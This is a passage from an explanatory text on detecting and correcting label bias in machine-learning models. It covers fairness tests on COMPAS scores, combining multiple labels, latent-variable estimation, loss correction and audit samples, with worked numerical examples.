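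The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93 percent of the people in the data were white, and an outcome that is nearly always the same is easy to predict. Calibration does not correct for this. After calibration, a score with no information about race would give everyone a 93 percent chance of being white, for an average loss of about 0.25, while a score with no information about grades would give everyone a 50 percent chance of being above the median, for an average loss of 0.69.

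Other evidence supports the concern about the ordinary model. Its scores had an AUC of 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, and AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is. The concern is harder to judge for the model trained to hide race. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, so it may have failed mainly because so few people in the data were not white.

The same weakness could let a bad model pass. Suppose 5 percent of people have the permitted outcome and the model has no information that helps predict it. Its average loss for the outcome is about 0.20. If the model also predicts which of two equally large groups each person belongs to with 80 percent confidence, and is right 80 percent of the time, its loss for group membership is 0.50. The model would pass the test even though it predicts group membership far better than the outcome.

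In the criminal justice data, Coston tested COMPAS scores with rearrest within two years as the permitted outcome. The scores did not pass when the forbidden outcome was being under 25. They narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a cut-off of 0.025 after allowing for two tests. A slightly larger sample might have changed the result for race.

A pass would have shown only that COMPAS scores track rearrest more closely than they track race, not that rearrest is a fair measure of reoffending. The model that copies the invented company's records would pass easily, because it predicts the recorded label perfectly and the applicant's group imperfectly, yet it rejects 100 good applicants from group B.

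The test can therefore detect one kind of failure, but it cannot measure or correct label bias. If a model fails the test, Coston advises its developers to collect more data and then reconsider what they are predicting. Adjusting a model repeatedly until it passes would make the pass meaningless.

### How much the choice of label matters

Organisations often have several plausible labels and no way to tell which is best. They can at least check each model against the outcomes it was not trained on, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with medical spending and illness. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) extended this check to every weighted combination of three labels, using the artificial patient records that Obermeyer's team had released.

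They first repeated the earlier comparison of models trained on total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The choice of label again affected the share of Black patients selected much more than the share of costs and illnesses covered.

The researchers then put the three models' scores on a common scale and combined them with different weights, much as Ruth and Omar weighted selling and helping. Changing the weights changed the decision for nearly 5 percent of patients. When the researchers used a single label and varied the model slightly, the decision changed for only about 1 to 2 percent. The choice of label therefore mattered more than the choice among good models for one label.

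The method also identifies people for whom the choice of weights makes no difference. When the programme selected the top 10 percent of patients, more than half of them were selected whatever the weights. A hospital can defend those selections without deciding which label is best, and it could ask doctors to review the rest.

This bounds how much the choice of label can matter among the labels considered, but it does not detect a bias that they all share. Costs and recorded illnesses both depend on seeing a doctor, so someone who never sees one could be left out under every set of weights.

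### Estimating the hidden quality from several measures

Boeschoten and colleagues estimated patients' health from eight measures, including costs, blood pressure, anaemia and the number of chronic conditions. Their model treats health as a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly but that influences the measures. It assumes that, among equally healthy patients, an error in one measure is unrelated to errors in the others. The variation that the measures share then reflects health, and the rest is error.

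The researchers predicted this latent health score from patients' earlier records. Under a cost model adjusted for race, Black patients had still had 0.58 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. With the latent health score, the gap was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Some improvement was to be expected, because the number of chronic conditions was one of the eight measures in the score.

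The approach can also estimate how biased each measure is relative to the others. At the same level of latent health, white patients' costs were about 22 percent higher than Black patients'. Kidney function and avoidable costs differed much less by race, which makes them more promising as labels.

Latent-variable models can detect and correct a bias that affects some measures more than others, but not one that affects all of them equally. If three supervisors each mark women down by the same amount, their ratings will agree, and the model will estimate lower performance for the women.

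A similar idea works for yes-or-no labels. Suppose three managers each judge the same employees, make their mistakes independently, and are as likely to be wrong about a good employee as about a bad one. Let *a*₁ be the first manager's accuracy and *A*₁₂ the share of employees on whom the first two managers agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *A*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). Writing the same equation for each pair and solving gives:

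(2*a*₁ − 1)² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) / (2*A*₂₃ − 1)

If the first two managers agree on 74 percent of employees, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent, the right side of the equation is 0.64. This gives the first manager an accuracy of 90 percent, without anyone having checked the verdicts. An accuracy of 10 percent would also solve the equation, so the company has to assume that the manager does better than chance.

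Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, develop a more general version for labels produced by language models. It needs at least three sets of labels. It allows error rates to vary from case to case and to differ between cases that are truly positive and cases that are truly negative. It corrects averages and other statistics calculated from the labels, rather than the individual labels.

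The assumption that errors are independent is often doubtful. If all three managers overlook good work on the night shift, they will agree more often and seem more accurate than they are. Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Egami and Shin therefore assume only that errors are independent among cases with the same recorded features. This solves the problem if the company records who works nights, but not if the managers share a prejudice that no recorded feature captures.

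All these methods assume that the labellers are trying to report the same truth. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way to check this assumption. They attribute disagreement to four sources: hard cases, labellers' lasting habits, temporary lapses, for example from tiredness, and real differences in interpretation. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one sentence followed from the other. Two months later, they judged whether each label and its written explanation made sense.

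Whether a label was accepted depended at least as much on who was judging it as on how hard the case was, and certain pairs of people accepted each other's labels unusually often. If there were one shared truth, the difficulty of the case should have mattered most. Chew and colleagues take this as evidence that the labellers had different but consistent interpretations. With only four people, the evidence is suggestive at most. A strict judge may also have the same idea of the truth as a lenient one but demand a better explanation.

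The check can detect disagreement behind a single label, but it cannot settle it. If Ruth and Omar disagree because they value different things, a latent-variable model that combines their verdicts will produce a standard that neither holds.

### Correcting labels by assuming how they go wrong

A company with only one label can still correct it if it makes an assumption about the label's errors. This assumption links the decision criterion to the label, and Guerdan and colleagues call the link a measurement model.

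Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels would satisfy a chosen fairness condition, such as equal shares of positive labels in each group. They also assume that the biased labels differ from the true ones as little as that amount of bias allows. Under these assumptions, a developer can get the result that the true labels would have given by training on the biased labels and weighting some cases more heavily. The developer finds the weights by training a model, measuring how far it is from meeting the fairness condition, adjusting the weights and repeating.

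In the invented company, 150 people in group B have a positive label and 350 have a negative one. If CVs reveal only an applicant's group, the ordinary model gives everyone in group B a score of 0.3. Counting each positive label in the group as 2⅓ labels raises the positive total to 350, equal to the negative total, so the score rises to the correct value of 0.5.

Another company could have identical records, all of them accurate, so that only 150 people in group B are good. Reweighting would produce the same score of 0.5, which is too high for this company. The method corrects the bias if the assumption about the groups is true and creates a new error if it is false, and the records can't show which is the case.

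Loss correction replaces the assumption that the groups are equal with an assumption about error rates. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, study labels that are wrong at different rates in different groups but otherwise at random. They show that imposing a fairness constraint without accounting for those rates can make a model both less accurate and less fair. They correct for this by changing the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise.

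Let ℓ₁ be the usual loss for a prediction when the label is positive, and ℓ₀ the loss when it is negative. In group B, the records miss 40 percent of good employees and make no other mistakes. The corrected loss leaves ℓ₀ unchanged for negative labels and uses this for positive ones:

(ℓ₁ − 0.4ℓ₀) / 0.6

A good employee in group B has a positive label 60 percent of the time and a negative one 40 percent of the time, so the average corrected loss for a good employee is:

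0.6 × (ℓ₁ − 0.4ℓ₀) / 0.6 + 0.4ℓ₀ = ℓ₁

This is the loss the employee would have had with the right label. With enough data, the effect in this example is to divide group B's scores by 0.6, which turns 0.3 into 0.5.

If the company wrongly assumed that the records miss 20 percent of good employees, the corrected score would be 0.375, and if it assumed 60 percent, the score would be 0.75. Smaller mistakes about the rate may do little harm. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the labels had a 30 percent chance of bias. Accuracy was highest when the developer assumed the right rate, and it fell only slightly for rates close to it.

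A wrong assumption about which employees are mislabeled can do more damage. Suppose 200 people in group B have degrees, of whom 150 are good employees, and all 150 have positive labels. Of the 300 without degrees, 100 are good and none has a positive label. The overall rate of missed employees is still 40 percent. A model that sees degrees gives scores of 0.75 and 0. Dividing by 0.6 to correct for the missed employees gives 1.25 and 0, so the good employees without degrees still score 0. A probability of 1.25 is an obvious sign that the assumption is wrong, but most violations produce no such sign.

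A developer cannot avoid the problem by estimating the error rates from the biased labels during training. Adriaensen and colleagues note that many combinations of model and error rates would fit those labels equally well, just as different rates of offending can produce the same arrest figures. They recommend taking the error rates from domain knowledge or from a small set of cases that have both biased and unbiased labels.

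They tested their correction on the student data in which participants had predicted exam results with a bias against boys. When the error rates were known, the correction predicted the real results better than the fairness methods they compared it with. The other methods appeared better when judged against the participants' biased predictions, so a company without good labels might have chosen one of those.

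A developer who can give only a range for the label's error rates can still calculate bounds on the true figures. Using rubrics or dropping features doesn't require error rates, because these methods limit how much of the bias reaches the model without changing the labels.

### Better labels for a small sample

An audit sample is a random selection of cases for which the organisation gets a much better label. A company might have independent assessors watch people work, and a hospital might give patients a full examination. The organisation has to choose the cases at random, because a sample of cases that assessors find interesting will be unrepresentative. The chance of selection can vary from case to case as long as the organisation knows it, and someone with a one in ten chance then counts as ten people.

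Suppose the company audits 100 of the 500 people in group B. On average, it will find that 50 are good and that the records had marked 30 of them as good. From the audit alone, the company would estimate that 50 percent of the group is good, with a margin of about 9 points either way. It can reduce that margin by starting from the records, which mark 30 percent of the whole group as good, and adding the average error of 20 points found in the audit. The estimate is still 50 percent, but the margin falls to about 7 points.

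Egami and Shin describe methods that combine many cheap labels with a few accurate ones in this way. These methods require no assumptions about the errors in the cheap labels. If those labels are poor, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. An audit can therefore detect bias, measure it and supply the error rates for a loss correction.

Comparing two models can take fewer checks. The invented company's two models disagree about 140 of the 1,000 applicants, and in each case exactly one is right. Model 2 is right in about 95 of the 140 cases. If the company audits a random 50 of them, Model 2 will on average be right in about 34 of those cases, or 68 percent, with a margin of error of about 10 points. That is enough to show that Model 2 is more accurate, even though it scored 14 points lower against the records.

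If each good label takes a paid week of trial work, fifty of them cost about a year's wages for one worker, plus the assessors' time. Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many checks when the sample is a small part of the group, and each group needs its own large enough sample. An employer also has to give some people it would normally reject a chance to do the work, to learn about them.

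The audit is only as accurate as its labels. Assessors who share the managers' prejudice will confirm the records, and assessors who judge merit need to know whose standard they are applying. For some criteria, better labels are unavailable whatever the budget. For example, a court cannot find out for certain which defendants in a sample of 50 it released committed a crime.
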